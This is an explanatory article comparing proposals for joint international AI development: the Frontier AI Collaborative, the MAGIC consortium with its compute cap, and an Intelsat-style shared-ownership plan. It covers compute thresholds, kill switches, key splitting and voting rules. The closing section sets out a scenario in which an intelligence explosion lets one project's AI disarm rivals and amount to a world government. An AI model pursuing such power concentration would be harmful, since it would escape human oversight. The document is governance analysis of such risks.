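# Proposals for an international joint AI project, and the doubts about them

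## What a joint AI project is, and the 2023 plan for shared access

A joint AI project is an organisation through which several countries jointly develop, hold or study advanced artificial intelligence. Competing private companies build the most capable AI systems, but since 2023 several researchers in AI safety and governance have proposed that states pool their efforts instead. Of the three most detailed designs, the Frontier AI Collaborative would share access to advanced AI among its members, the MAGIC consortium would ban comparable work everywhere else, and a plan modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat would divide ownership and votes among the participating countries.

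### What states would pool, and why

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some proposals concern future artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans at essentially all economically useful mental work. Developers train a frontier system by running enormous quantities of text and other data through a neural network and repeatedly adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. The finished weights are the model. The policy researcher Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, describes them as "just a list of numbers", and anyone who copies the list has the model without having paid for the training.

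Training compute is the total calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. According to Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and its successor GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. Writing in 2024, Belfield thought another increase of that size was possible by 2030, at a cumulative cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Governments can measure compute in advance, while a model's abilities often become clear only after training. Regulators have therefore settled on compute thresholds, commonly 10²⁶ FLOP, above which a model gets extra scrutiny. Stricter proposals would ban training above the threshold.

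The most obvious reason for countries to pool resources is cost, which has little to do with safety. Another is to avoid depending on foreign AI systems. Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%, and urges mid-sized powers to combine their computing power, talent and data so they don't have to rely on those systems.

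The safety case for a joint project starts from the idea of a race, in which developers cut safety work for fear that a rival will get there first. Brundage argues that several companies now have similar capabilities, so none has much time to spare. A single project with a long lead could take its time, because a small rival would be too far behind to catch up even if it ignored safety altogether. Merging would also pool scarce experts. The best security engineer in the field, for example, currently protects only one developer's models, and perhaps not the most capable ones.

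Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, also argue for a joint project on grounds of legitimacy. In their view, a private company that builds sufficiently powerful AI is making decisions for humanity as a whole, and a body with representative membership has a better claim to make them. They also suggest that one consolidated developer may be easier to secure than many. They note that this may be wrong, because several developers trying different approaches to safety might learn faster than one developer trying a single approach.

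### Precedents, and the several meanings of "CERN for AI"

Most of the precedents come from physics. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, many states share one site and the cost of equipment that few could afford alone. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) issues nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear facilities. In 1946 the United States proposed an international Atomic Development Authority with much broader powers. It would have owned or managed the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, but states never agreed to create it.

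A joint AI project is popularly called a "CERN for AI", but the name causes confusion. Sastry and colleagues distinguish four possible meanings. The loosest is a shared computing centre for any large AI research project. A "CERN for Frontier AI" would train frontier models itself. A "CERN for AI for Good" would apply AI to public goods such as clean energy and medical research, and a "CERN for AI Safety" would study how to understand and control AI systems' behaviour.

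The choice among them matters because a shared computing centre provides machine time, whereas a joint training run produces weights that someone has to protect. Sastry and colleagues describe several ways to share such a model. Customers could send it requests through an API, an interface that never exposes the weights. The project could instead transfer the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member country, which Sastry and colleagues consider an extremely hard security problem. It could also publish the weights, perhaps once more capable models existed and if the risk looked low enough.

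European politicians have mostly used the name "CERN for AI" in the computing sense. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called a programme of very large computing centres "akin to a CERN for AI", in a statement reproduced in Datacenter Forum's *EU launches InvestAI to mobilise 200 billion investment in AI*. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reported in July 2026 that the Commission was offering 10 billion euros towards seven of these centres, each with at least 100,000 advanced chips. Other writers have used the phrase more broadly. Koukoulopoulos (2026), in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, applies it to scientists' use of AI tools.

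On 2 December 2026, seven European governments and the Commission took a step towards a joint laboratory, as opposed to a joint data centre. They launched the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit laboratory committed to open science, with more than a billion euros to start, according to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). It is expected to open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Participating countries plan to contribute 100 million chip-hours of public computing a year. That equals roughly 11,400 chips running around the clock, about a ninth of one planned gigafactory, while Belfield's projected training run for 2030 would need tens of millions of chips. The initiative does pool resources, but its purpose is to strengthen European research, and its commitment to openness is hard to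 reconcile with any plan to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

Critics think the ambiguity does harm. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a 2026 essay, argues that the politically realistic version is a new laboratory trying to catch up, which would do little for safety. It argues that a merger of the leading companies combined with a pause would help, but is unlikely to happen. Sastry and colleagues worry instead that an ambitious version might hold more power than almost any international organisation in history, and that an oppressive government might capture it. They add that nobody has yet described a way of governing it that would satisfy everyone with a stake.

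### The survey of July 2023

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed the Frontier AI Collaborative. Three of the paper's eleven authors, Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and Allan Dafoe, worked at Google DeepMind, and Brundage was then at OpenAI. A joint project would probably have to obtain its models from these two companies. Most of the other authors held posts at universities, including Oxford, Montréal, Toronto, Columbia, Harvard and Stanford.

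Ho (2023), in *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, a summary for general readers, grants that analogies with CERN or the IAEA are a useful start but warns that AI will be unlike particle physics or nuclear technology. The paper accordingly begins with the jobs that might need doing at an international level and only afterwards asks what kind of body could do them. It identifies eight. Four concern research and technology:

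- conducting or supporting AI safety research
- building consensus on opportunities and risks
- developing frontier AI
- distributing frontier AI and enabling access to it

The rest concern rules:

- setting safety norms and standards
- helping countries put the standards into practice
- monitoring compliance
- controlling inputs such as computing power, data and models

Ho and colleagues group these functions into four model institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to assess what is known about the technology's opportunities and risks, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate change. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international standards, help states adopt them and possibly check that states comply. The other two, the Frontier AI Collaborative and the AI Safety Project, are joint projects in the sense used here.

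The paper does not campaign for either. A grid near its beginning pairs the eight functions with four goals (spreading beneficial technology, harmonising regulation, ensuring safe development and use, and managing geopolitical risks) and marks each pairing yes, no or maybe. Developing frontier AI gets three maybes and a no, while safety research gets one maybe and three noes. The conclusion is just as reserved: "nor do we argue that our institutional grouping is the most promising".

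### The Frontier AI Collaborative

The Collaborative would be an international partnership of governments and private companies. Because frontier systems cost so much to develop, Ho and colleagues expect it to rely on what industry already has. It could contract with a developer for access to a model or pay for innovation that the market neglects. It could also develop its own systems.

Their main analogy for this side of the work is Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies on behalf of low-income countries. Gavi also makes advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product before anyone has developed it, to give companies a reason to do the research. An AI equivalent would pool money from member states and development programmes, then negotiate with the leading developers. It would work with local businesses, charities and governments to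 find out what people need, set fair prices, and pay for the education and infrastructure that make access useful.

Spreading benefits in this way is the first of the Collaborative's two possible aims. The argument for it is that private firms don't meet every need. A commercial model may work badly in some languages or reflect the wrong values for some societies, and its price may shut out the people who would gain most. Firms also restrict access to protect their trade secrets, which can block socially valuable uses that need more access than ordinary customers get.

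The second aim, which Ho and colleagues introduce with the words "more speculatively", is to give a broad coalition legitimate access to powerful AI. The closer analogy here is the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank, which holds a reserve of low-enriched uranium for countries whose commercial supply fails. Countries must accept IAEA safeguards to qualify. The aim depends on two mechanisms.

The Collaborative would offer membership and access to its safe technology as a reward to countries that join a governance regime, for instance by agreeing to regulate AI more strictly or to restrict its military development. A government that saw little benefit in the rules might accept them to get the technology. This incentive depends on how much better the members' technology is than what outsiders can buy or download, so a Collaborative that fell behind the frontier would lose bargaining power.

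The other mechanism is that a neutral coalition with powerful AI should make rivals less tempted to rush. If two powers compete and each believes the loser will end up at the winner's mercy, each has a strong reason to cut corners. With a neutral coalition, coming second is less of a disaster, because the loser can turn to the coalition and the winner has less power over everyone else. In Brundage's account, one project instead calms the race by getting so far ahead that nobody can threaten it. The neutral coalition only needs to be strong enough to matter, though the rivals would also have to believe it is neutral. Ho and colleagues give the idea a single sentence, with no model or historical case to support it, so it is best treated as a hypothesis.

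They also think the Collaborative's systems could be used for protection. Experts could use them to study threats before similar models became common, and to fix security flaws in critical infrastructure, detect disinformation campaigns or monitor compliance with AI rules. The case for this head start depends on falling costs. The paper cites estimates that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance drops about tenfold every two years. At that rate, performance that costs $100 million in compute today would cost $1 million in four years, and far more people could afford it.

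The paper's most serious doubt concerns this same protective use. AI is dual-use, meaning it can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes, and the systems strong enough to protect against dangerous AI "may pose an exceptional misuse risk", because their makers would probably derive them from highly capable general-purpose models. A model that can find the flaws in a power grid's software so that engineers can repair them can find the same flaws for an attacker. Sharing the model widely makes a leak more likely. Thieves might copy the weights from the machines that run it, and even a customer who never sees the weights might train an imitation on the model's answers. The Gavi analogy doesn't address this risk, because a country uses up a shipment of vaccine, while anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them without limit.

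Ho and colleagues suggest several safeguards:

- The Collaborative should have a clear mandate, and its members should understand the risks of present and future models well enough to accept limits on distribution.
- It should maintain strong security, above all over any movement of model weights.
- It may have to exclude states that are likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, or admit only those that have already joined a governance regime.

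Each state left out makes the coalition less broad, and breadth was much of the reason for calling its access legitimate. The paper does not work through this problem. Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, a European plan, offers a compromise with tiers of membership that would let the project expand while protecting sensitive technology. Brundage's later essay proposes doing the work in stages, with secure chips and data centres first, then an agreed safety plan, and only then more capable models, with distilled versions released to the world at the end. That would reduce the danger of theft, but would leave open what recipients do with a powerful model once they have it.

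The development aim is also difficult to meet, because poor infrastructure, a shortage of training and weak local markets hold countries back more than lack of access does. Overcoming these obstacles would take substantial resources. The paper concludes that a Collaborative may be a viable way to spread AI's benefits, but questions whether it would compete well with other development programmes. The paper also finds it unclear whether a Collaborative would be a viable way to develop powerful technology and keep it under control. It would have to pursue systems powerful enough to affect international stability while keeping dangerous ones from spreading.

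### The AI Safety Project

The AI Safety Project is narrower. Modelled on CERN and the fusion experiment ITER, it would research how to make advanced AI reliable and harder to misuse, with no duty to give its members powerful systems. Companies and countries tend to underfund safety research because it is a public good, meaning that those who pay for it cannot keep all the benefit. The Project would respond by working at a large scale, with its own computing power and engineers, access to leading models by agreement with their developers, and enough prestige to attract researchers who would otherwise work on something else. Ho and colleagues expect frontier developers, civil society groups and governments such as those of the United States and Britain to start it, with broader membership later. It would publish its safety findings openly and could license commercially valuable by-products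 to its members.

Access to models is the first obstacle. Researchers who can examine a model closely may be able to copy its weights, clone it from its outputs, or learn enough about its design and training to reproduce it. Developers therefore have commercial reasons to refuse access, and granting it still carries a risk, though a smaller one, that the technology will spread. Chatham House, the London policy institute, also concludes that a CERN-like body studying frontier safety would need privileged, structured access to companies' systems.

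Ho and colleagues propose restricted membership, compartments for sensitive information and internal review. They also point out that different kinds of research need different degrees of access. Staff can develop tests for dangerous abilities through an API. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network's internal parts do, requires access to a model's weights, but it may not need those of the newest and most sensitive model. This distinction is the most practical part of the paper because it would let a project begin useful work before any developer agrees to hand over its best system.

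The other obstacle is staffing. A prestigious international project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier AI, where they can see how the systems are developed and are needed to notice when a training run goes wrong. Joint appointments or advisory roles would reduce this loss. The paper leaves open whether the Project would be the best way to make technical progress on safety.

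The line between the two projects could also shift. Ho and colleagues think a Collaborative would probably do safety research in any case and could, with more resources, become a leading Safety Project itself. A government that prefers the narrower Safety Project would therefore need to decide at the founding whether it may ever train and distribute its own frontier models.

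## Banning rival projects: the MAGIC proposal

The Frontier AI Collaborative would have worked alongside private developers. Three months after it was proposed, in October 2023, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a joint project that would replace them at the frontier. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would outlaw such work everywhere else. Miotti, then head of governance at the AI company Conjecture, had outlined the same idea in TIME in September. That article, *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, called the body the "Multilateral AGI Consortium".

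### Why a single laboratory

Many proposals of the time relied on auditing finished models. Hausenloy and colleagues think this is too late, because a system may gain dangerous abilities quickly during training. They point out that governments don't wait for someone to engineer a biological weapon before controlling it. Overseers would therefore have to watch training as it happens and be able to stop it. The paper concludes that this requires one central facility and a ban on rival projects.

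The paper doesn't support the last step well enough. Inspectors with the power to halt a run could in principle work inside several licensed companies. The race between developers, which the paper mentions elsewhere, is a better argument for a monopoly. Connecting a system to the internet and giving it more compute makes it easier to sell, so competition favours less cautious designs.

### Four features and their costs

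MAGIC would be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective, and the paper concedes a limitation of each.

MAGIC's exclusivity would be enforced through a cap on training compute. Governments can find and count chips, and every kind of AI needs them, whatever its algorithm or data. Narrow systems for medical imaging or fraud detection would fall below the cap and continue as before. An acknowledged weakness is that compute becomes a less reliable measure of ability as better algorithms let smaller training runs match larger ones, so MAGIC would lower the cap over time.

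Because of its focus on safety, MAGIC would start with systems at about the level of GPT-4 and look for designs that researchers can understand and whose abilities have known limits, rather than simply build the next, larger model. It would move on to something more capable only after proving such a design safe, and would otherwise stop and wait.

Hausenloy and colleagues admit there is little evidence so far for safer designs. One candidate, "Cognitive Emulations", imitates human reasoning steps to keep a system predictable, and it was Conjecture's own research programme. They also accept that none of the candidates could compete with an ordinary model that used more compute.

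Success would bring a different danger. If MAGIC found a way to get the same ability from a smaller opaque network, anyone who learned the technique could apply it to the largest existing network and get a much stronger system with none of the safety. The paper therefore proposes that MAGIC vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries. The AI Safety Project, by contrast, would publish its safety findings openly.

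For security, MAGIC would keep its computers off the internet and split its scientists into groups with limited knowledge of each other's work. Staff would accept background checks, monitoring of their private lives, secrecy agreements backed by prison terms, and a bar on similar work after they leave. The paper suggests Singapore as a site because it has good relations with both the United States and China. It cites the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, as proof that a large project can be kept secret. But the physicist Klaus Fuchs was passing details of the bomb to the Soviet Union at the time.

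This arrangement would slow research. The paper acknowledges, as Sastry and colleagues do, that several groups may learn faster than one. As a compromise, it suggests a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, which would sacrifice some security and control.

The collective feature is meant to make the ban worth joining. The United States and China might lead, but every country could sign the treaty and share the benefits. The first benefits would be scientific results from narrow systems like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. General-purpose systems would come later, if MAGIC judged them safe, and members would share the economic gains.

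Wide membership, however, makes leaks more likely, as it would in the Collaborative. The paper therefore proposes that most states stop large training runs on their territory and receive the benefits, while a small group of vetted experts does the sensitive work. This deals with the conflict between breadth and secrecy more directly than the Collaborative did, but most members would have to give up their own frontier programmes without being able to see what the laboratory was doing. The paper lists criteria for choosing the experts (skill, conflicts of interest, security and national representation) but does not say who would apply them.

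### Enforcing the ban

Enforcement would proceed in steps:

1. Each member state orders the cloud-computing companies on its territory to refuse training runs above the cap.
2. Members verify one another's enforcement, possibly with inspections like those of the IAEA.
3. Members track the specialised chips that AI training requires, for example through an international chip directory.
4. Members withhold those chips, their designs and the equipment for making them from states that stay outside or break the rules.

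Hausenloy and colleagues believe the first step needs no new domestic monitoring, since cloud companies already record the size of their customers' computing jobs. That is true for developers who rent their computers. But a company with its own data centres would be reporting on itself, so catching a violation there would depend on the chip directory.

The paper suggests a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Training GPT-4, which had come out seven months earlier, took about twenty times as much, so only MAGIC could have trained another model like it. The largest known training run is now Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times the cap, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. Developers often keep the figure secret, so newer models may have used more. The plan modelled on Intelsat sets the threshold at 10²⁷ FLOP.

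A footnote in the paper describes a less strict variant with two thresholds. National authorities would monitor and audit training runs above a lower "Frontier Threshold" and, by default, prohibit those above a higher "Horizon Threshold".

The more actors could break the ban, the harder it would be to police. The paper quotes an estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a leading model. But training a leading model takes far more compute than the cap allows. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, has more recently drafted an international agreement that also bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of a run that size at around a million dollars, and far more than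 30 organisations can spend that much.

### How a compute threshold ages

A fixed cap gets weaker every year as the compute needed for a given ability falls. Suppose an ability needs 10²⁴ FLOP today and the requirement falls threefold each year, a rate MIRI cites from a 2024 estimate. After three years the ability would need 10²⁴ / 27, or about 4 × 10²² FLOP, and a cap set at 10²⁴ would have to fall just as far to keep it out of reach.

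More recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its higher figure by tracking which model has reached each level of ability with the least training compute.

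The last column of the table below shows what each rate would mean for an inspector. It is based on MIRI's calculation that 16 H100s, Nvidia chips common in AI training, would need 730 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Annual fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Cap after three years (FLOP) | Time to reach that cap on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Epoch AI, low end | 1.3 × 10²³ | 91 days |
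| 3-fold | 2024 estimate cited by MIRI | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 10²¹ | 18 hours |
| 50-fold | Epoch AI, high end | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 8 minutes |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 5 minutes |

MIRI doubts that anyone can reliably monitor a cluster as small as 16 chips. At the tenfold rate, inspectors would have to detect an overnight job on such a cluster within three years. The promise to leave ordinary AI work alone would become hard to keep even sooner. MIRI's agreement starts monitoring at 10²² FLOP, a level chosen so that hobbyists don't cross it by accident, and at the tenfold rate the ban itself would fall to that level after two years.

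These rates come from a period of open competition and may not persist under a ban. Epoch AI's article suggests that much of the measured progress may come from a few inventions that help large training runs more than small ones. In one experiment it describes, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If that pattern holds generally, developers kept below a cap would improve more slowly than the table implies.

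Better training data, however, can make models under the compute cap more capable. A small model can learn from a larger one's outputs with little compute, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the compute. Models above the cap already exist, some with published weights, and developers could keep using them for distillation.

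MIRI's agreement is meant to slow the erosion by restricting research on algorithms as well as compute. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval, and inspectors would probably check that the runs used only methods known before the agreement. MAGIC restricts only compute, so outsiders could keep improving their methods below the cap, and the cap would always be lowered after the progress had already happened.

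### From the consortium to a twenty-year ban

Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address political feasibility or the laws a ban would need. They only sketch a route in which the United States and a few other countries impose national bans that later grow into a treaty. Their main precedent is the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But industry had a substitute for those chemicals, whereas MAGIC would impose the ban first and then look for the safe alternative.

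Miotti and a co-author, Wasil, soon built MAGIC into a broader plan, written for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. The current version is credited to Miotti alone: Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, keeps the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and gives MAGIC the job of setting and revising it. Below the cap is a "danger threshold". A company that wanted to train a model between the two would first have to convince a regulator certified by MAGIC that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low. Miotti concedes that experts do not yet know how to show this, so for now the middle tier would amount to a ban as well. (The paper also warns that a cap set too low would let AGI emerge outside MAGIC. This is backwards, since the danger comes from a cap set too high.)

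The plan adds a "kill switch", a system for officials to detect an emergency, raise the alarm and order companies or cloud providers to stop a training run or withdraw a model. Regulators would rehearse it, for instance by having OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Under the paper's timetable, one major country would adopt a cap and a kill switch, and most major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the summit, but no such treaty exists.

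MAGIC's exemption is hard to reconcile with the reason for the cap. If nobody knows how to control AGI, building it is dangerous in an international laboratory too, because guards and isolated networks protect against thieves much better than against the system itself. The exemption depends on MAGIC's promise to prove safety before expanding, and experts can't yet supply that proof. A companion draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, provided for the cap, emergency plans and talks on an enforcement agency, but left out the exempt consortium.

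*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from ControlAI, the campaign group Miotti founded, changed the order of events. It begins with measures to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, for 20 years. Its second phase builds international institutions to keep rival states from breaking the agreement. Humanity would develop "transformative AI under human control" only in the third phase. The plan still includes a joint development body, now called GUARD.

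In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti calls the 20 years a "forcing function", a definite number against which to test whether the measures would hold. Miotti also says that policy can't rely on compute thresholds alone, because better algorithms and longer computation when a model answers a question both make it more capable without a larger training run. *A Narrow Path* therefore restricts the use of AI systems to improve other AI systems. One reader objected that the rule's definition would cover nearly every useful system, including ChatGPT.

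Miotti's public campaign has since focused on prohibition. ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* presents its Direct Institutional Plan as a way to apply the principles of *A Narrow Path* to stopping superintelligence. In *The AI Ban We Need*, Miotti (2025) again cited the ozone layer as a case of countries acting together in time. In 2026, after Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit security flaws on its own, Miotti's *We are closer to AI extinction than we think* argued that AI systems were becoming threats in themselves, apart from the people who might misuse them. But Miotti has not withdrawn the consortium proposal, and the September 2025 version of *Taking control* still recommends MAGIC, with the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP.

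## Shared ownership and votes: the plan modelled on Intelsat

Under MAGIC, most countries would give up frontier AI without gaining much say over the one laboratory that could still build it. A later design would give them shares and votes. It is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites. The United States would still control most decisions, because the plan depends on American consent.

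### The satellite precedent

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar recount Intelsat's history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Forethought is a research organisation that studies how the world might handle the arrival of advanced AI.

In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked aides how the United States could win the space race. One answer was a global satellite system. The United States already led in communications satellites, and a network that reached developing nations would help it compete with the Soviet Union for influence there. The likely alternative was a monopoly owned by the telephone company AT&T, which had little commercial reason to serve poorer countries.

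The Communications Satellite Act of August 1962 set up a private company, COMSAT, to build a satellite system with other countries. Two years later the United States, a bloc of European states, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the interim agreements that created Intelsat. Members put in capital and paid for what they used. In return they got satellite service, a share of the profits and free access to the technical information. COMSAT managed the network and hired other companies to develop the hardware. The first satellite went up in April 1965, and by 1969 the system covered every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

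The interim agreements favoured the United States in exchange for a promise to negotiate permanent terms later. The permanent terms took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40% and took management away from COMSAT over a transition that lasted until 1979. Intelsat then lost business to regional satellite systems and fibre-optic cables, and the end of the Cold War removed much of the American motive for supporting it. It was privatised in 2001.

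### How the interim votes worked

Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. Most matters needed only a simple majority, which the United States held by itself. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the total vote. Canada, Australia and Japan together held only 8.5%, so at first these decisions also needed the agreement of at least one European country.

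If 60 days passed without a decision on certain matters, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5 points. The three non-European allies could supply exactly that, so Europe could delay such a decision but couldn't block it while those three sided with the United States.

MacAskill and Hadshar give the opening American share as 60.1% and the guaranteed minimum as 50.5%, but these figures are inconsistent. New members could together hold at most 17% of the votes, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion. A share of 60.1% would fall to 60.1 × 0.83 = 49.9%, and the other members could outvote the United States on everyday matters. The treaty's annex, in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives the American share as 61.0%, and the 19 opening shares add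 up to 100 only with that figure. The minimum is therefore 61.0 × 0.83 = 50.6%, which preserves the American majority.

In practice, Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously. The threat of a vote may have encouraged compromise, but the history offers little evidence of how well such voting rules work when the largest member badly wants something its partners oppose.

### Where satellites and AGI differ

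MacAskill and Hadshar take Intelsat as proof that countries can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic value, and can agree to do so quickly. The interim agreements came two years after the American law. The United States negotiated with a small group, the Europeans bargained as a bloc, and all sides postponed the hardest questions.

MacAskill and Hadshar also admit several differences between Intelsat and an AGI project. The most serious is AGI's military value. Armed forces ran their own classified satellite systems, and even so American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from them. AGI could help with intelligence analysis, cyberattacks, drone control and weapons research. MacAskill and Hadshar think a project could still work if only a few trusted countries had full access. But the United States could share the civilian satellite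 network while keeping the military one to itself. It couldn't split a general-purpose model this way, because the system that allies would want for their economies would also matter in a war.

Governments have also played a smaller part in developing AI than they did in developing satellites, so they have less expertise. Other differences make a deal easier. The economic gains from AGI could be so large that even a small share would be worth having. The United States also depends more on its allies than it did in the 1960s, especially on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that make advanced chips.

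The promise to renegotiate is harder to apply to AGI. In 1964 all sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which made later concessions natural. AGI might instead widen the American lead, and MacAskill and Hadshar accept that the United States might then be less willing to trade away its later influence. Allies therefore have less reason to trust a promise of better terms after AGI than Europe had to trust a promise of better terms after the first satellites.

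### The design of January 2026

MacAskill turned the precedent into a detailed plan, "Intelsat for AGI", in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The note includes a draft treaty, and MacAskill expects many of its specifics to be wrong. The central idea, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), an overview of this and related papers, is that most of the benefit of an international project comes from letting other countries influence a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project day to day.

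The plan has nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the "Five Eyes" countries, which already share intelligence. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen because they are essential to making chips. Taiwan is essential too, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Other governments and large companies could become members by buying shares and accepting the rules.

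The project would hire one or more existing developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and fund larger training runs than they would otherwise carry out. Members would need the project's approval to train their own models above 10²⁷ FLOP, and would have to accept oversight to confirm that those models were not gaining the ability to automate AI research. The project could revise the FLOP threshold, which starts a thousand times higher than MAGIC's cap.

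Countries outside the project could be "in good standing" if they verifiably stayed below the threshold, unless they had permission to exceed it, and did not attack members. They would receive:

- restricted access to the project's models through an API
- the right to trade in AI products
- a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty
- a share of the equity, and so of the profits

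Countries that lost good standing would lose all of this, and members would cut them out of AI-related trade.

The plan sets aside 10% of the equity for these countries, half divided equally among them and half by population. If about 190 countries qualified, India, with nearly 18% of the world's people, would get about 0.9% of the total. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment get a seat on the board, so even India, the world's most populous country, would have to buy shares to get one.

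### Guarding against an American takeover

Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, which might seize them once AGI existed. To deter this, the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. In a footnote to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept this. He suggests instead that each founder own a fraction of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. If the United States defected, its allies could then reduce the computing power available to it, but the American share would keep running.

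The project would also encrypt its model weights so that unlocking them would take two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. MacAskill mentions Shamir's Secret Sharing, a standard method for splitting a secret such as an encryption key. Here, a computer would choose a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the key, and give each founder the polynomial's value at a different point. Any six founders could combine their values to recover the polynomial and therefore the key, but five could learn nothing about it.

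Splitting the key has two difficulties. First, six allies could unlock the weights without the United States, although the voting rules give the Americans a veto over releasing them. Giving the United States extra pieces of the key would fix that. Second, a model can't run unless its weights are in usable form on the chips, so splitting the key protects a stored copy much better than one already running in an American data centre, where a takeover would be most likely.

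### Counting the votes

Countries would vote in proportion to their shares. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and non-founding members could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies could buy shares but not vote.

A simple majority decides most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. "Major decisions" need two thirds of the votes. In the draft treaty these include:

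- choosing the company that develops AGI
- limiting the values and loyalties that developers may give the AI
- deploying a model or releasing its weights
- ruling on whether a country is in good standing
- amending the treaty

The draft leaves unclear whether using a model inside the project counts as deployment. This is a serious gap because a model that speeds up AI research could change the balance of power before any customer can use it.

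Counted against all equity, the United States and every other founder together have 67%, barely more than the 66.7% required. Without votes from other countries, a single dissenting ally could block a major decision. But the result depends on which shares are in the total:

| Equity included in the total | Size of the total | American share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| All equity | 100 | 52.0% |
| All except the 23% for sale | 77 | 67.5% |
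| Founders' equity only | 67 | 77.6% |

The middle row would apply if companies bought the whole 23% and shares without votes weren't counted. It would also apply at the start, before the project had sold any of that equity, if only issued shares counted. In both cases the United States could make every major decision alone. The bottom row would apply if the reserved 10% carried no votes either. The draft doesn't make clear whether the reserved 10% carries votes, but it lists influence over decisions among the benefits that only members get.

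MacAskill's main text would prevent this by also requiring at least two thirds of the founders to agree to a major decision. The United States would then need five allies, and any four of the other founders could block a decision. The four chip-making countries could do so together, as could Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. But the draft treaty's voting clause omits this requirement and requires only two thirds of the vote share. If governments adopted the draft as written, one country could rewrite the treaty by itself.

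Intelsat's negotiators avoided the problem by requiring a fixed number of votes on top of the largest member's, so that member could never meet the requirement alone, however the shares changed. A drafter could copy that rule or restore the count of founders.

### Why the allies' votes matter

*AGI and World Government* (2026), a companion note from Forethought, makes the case for giving allies a real check. It considers an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly produce much more capable successors. Whoever governs the first project to build AGI decides what the AI is for and whom it obeys. If the explosion is large enough, that project soon has systems far more capable than anyone else's. It could then automate most of the economy, disarm its rivals and stop them from building anything similar, which would make its governing board a de facto world government.

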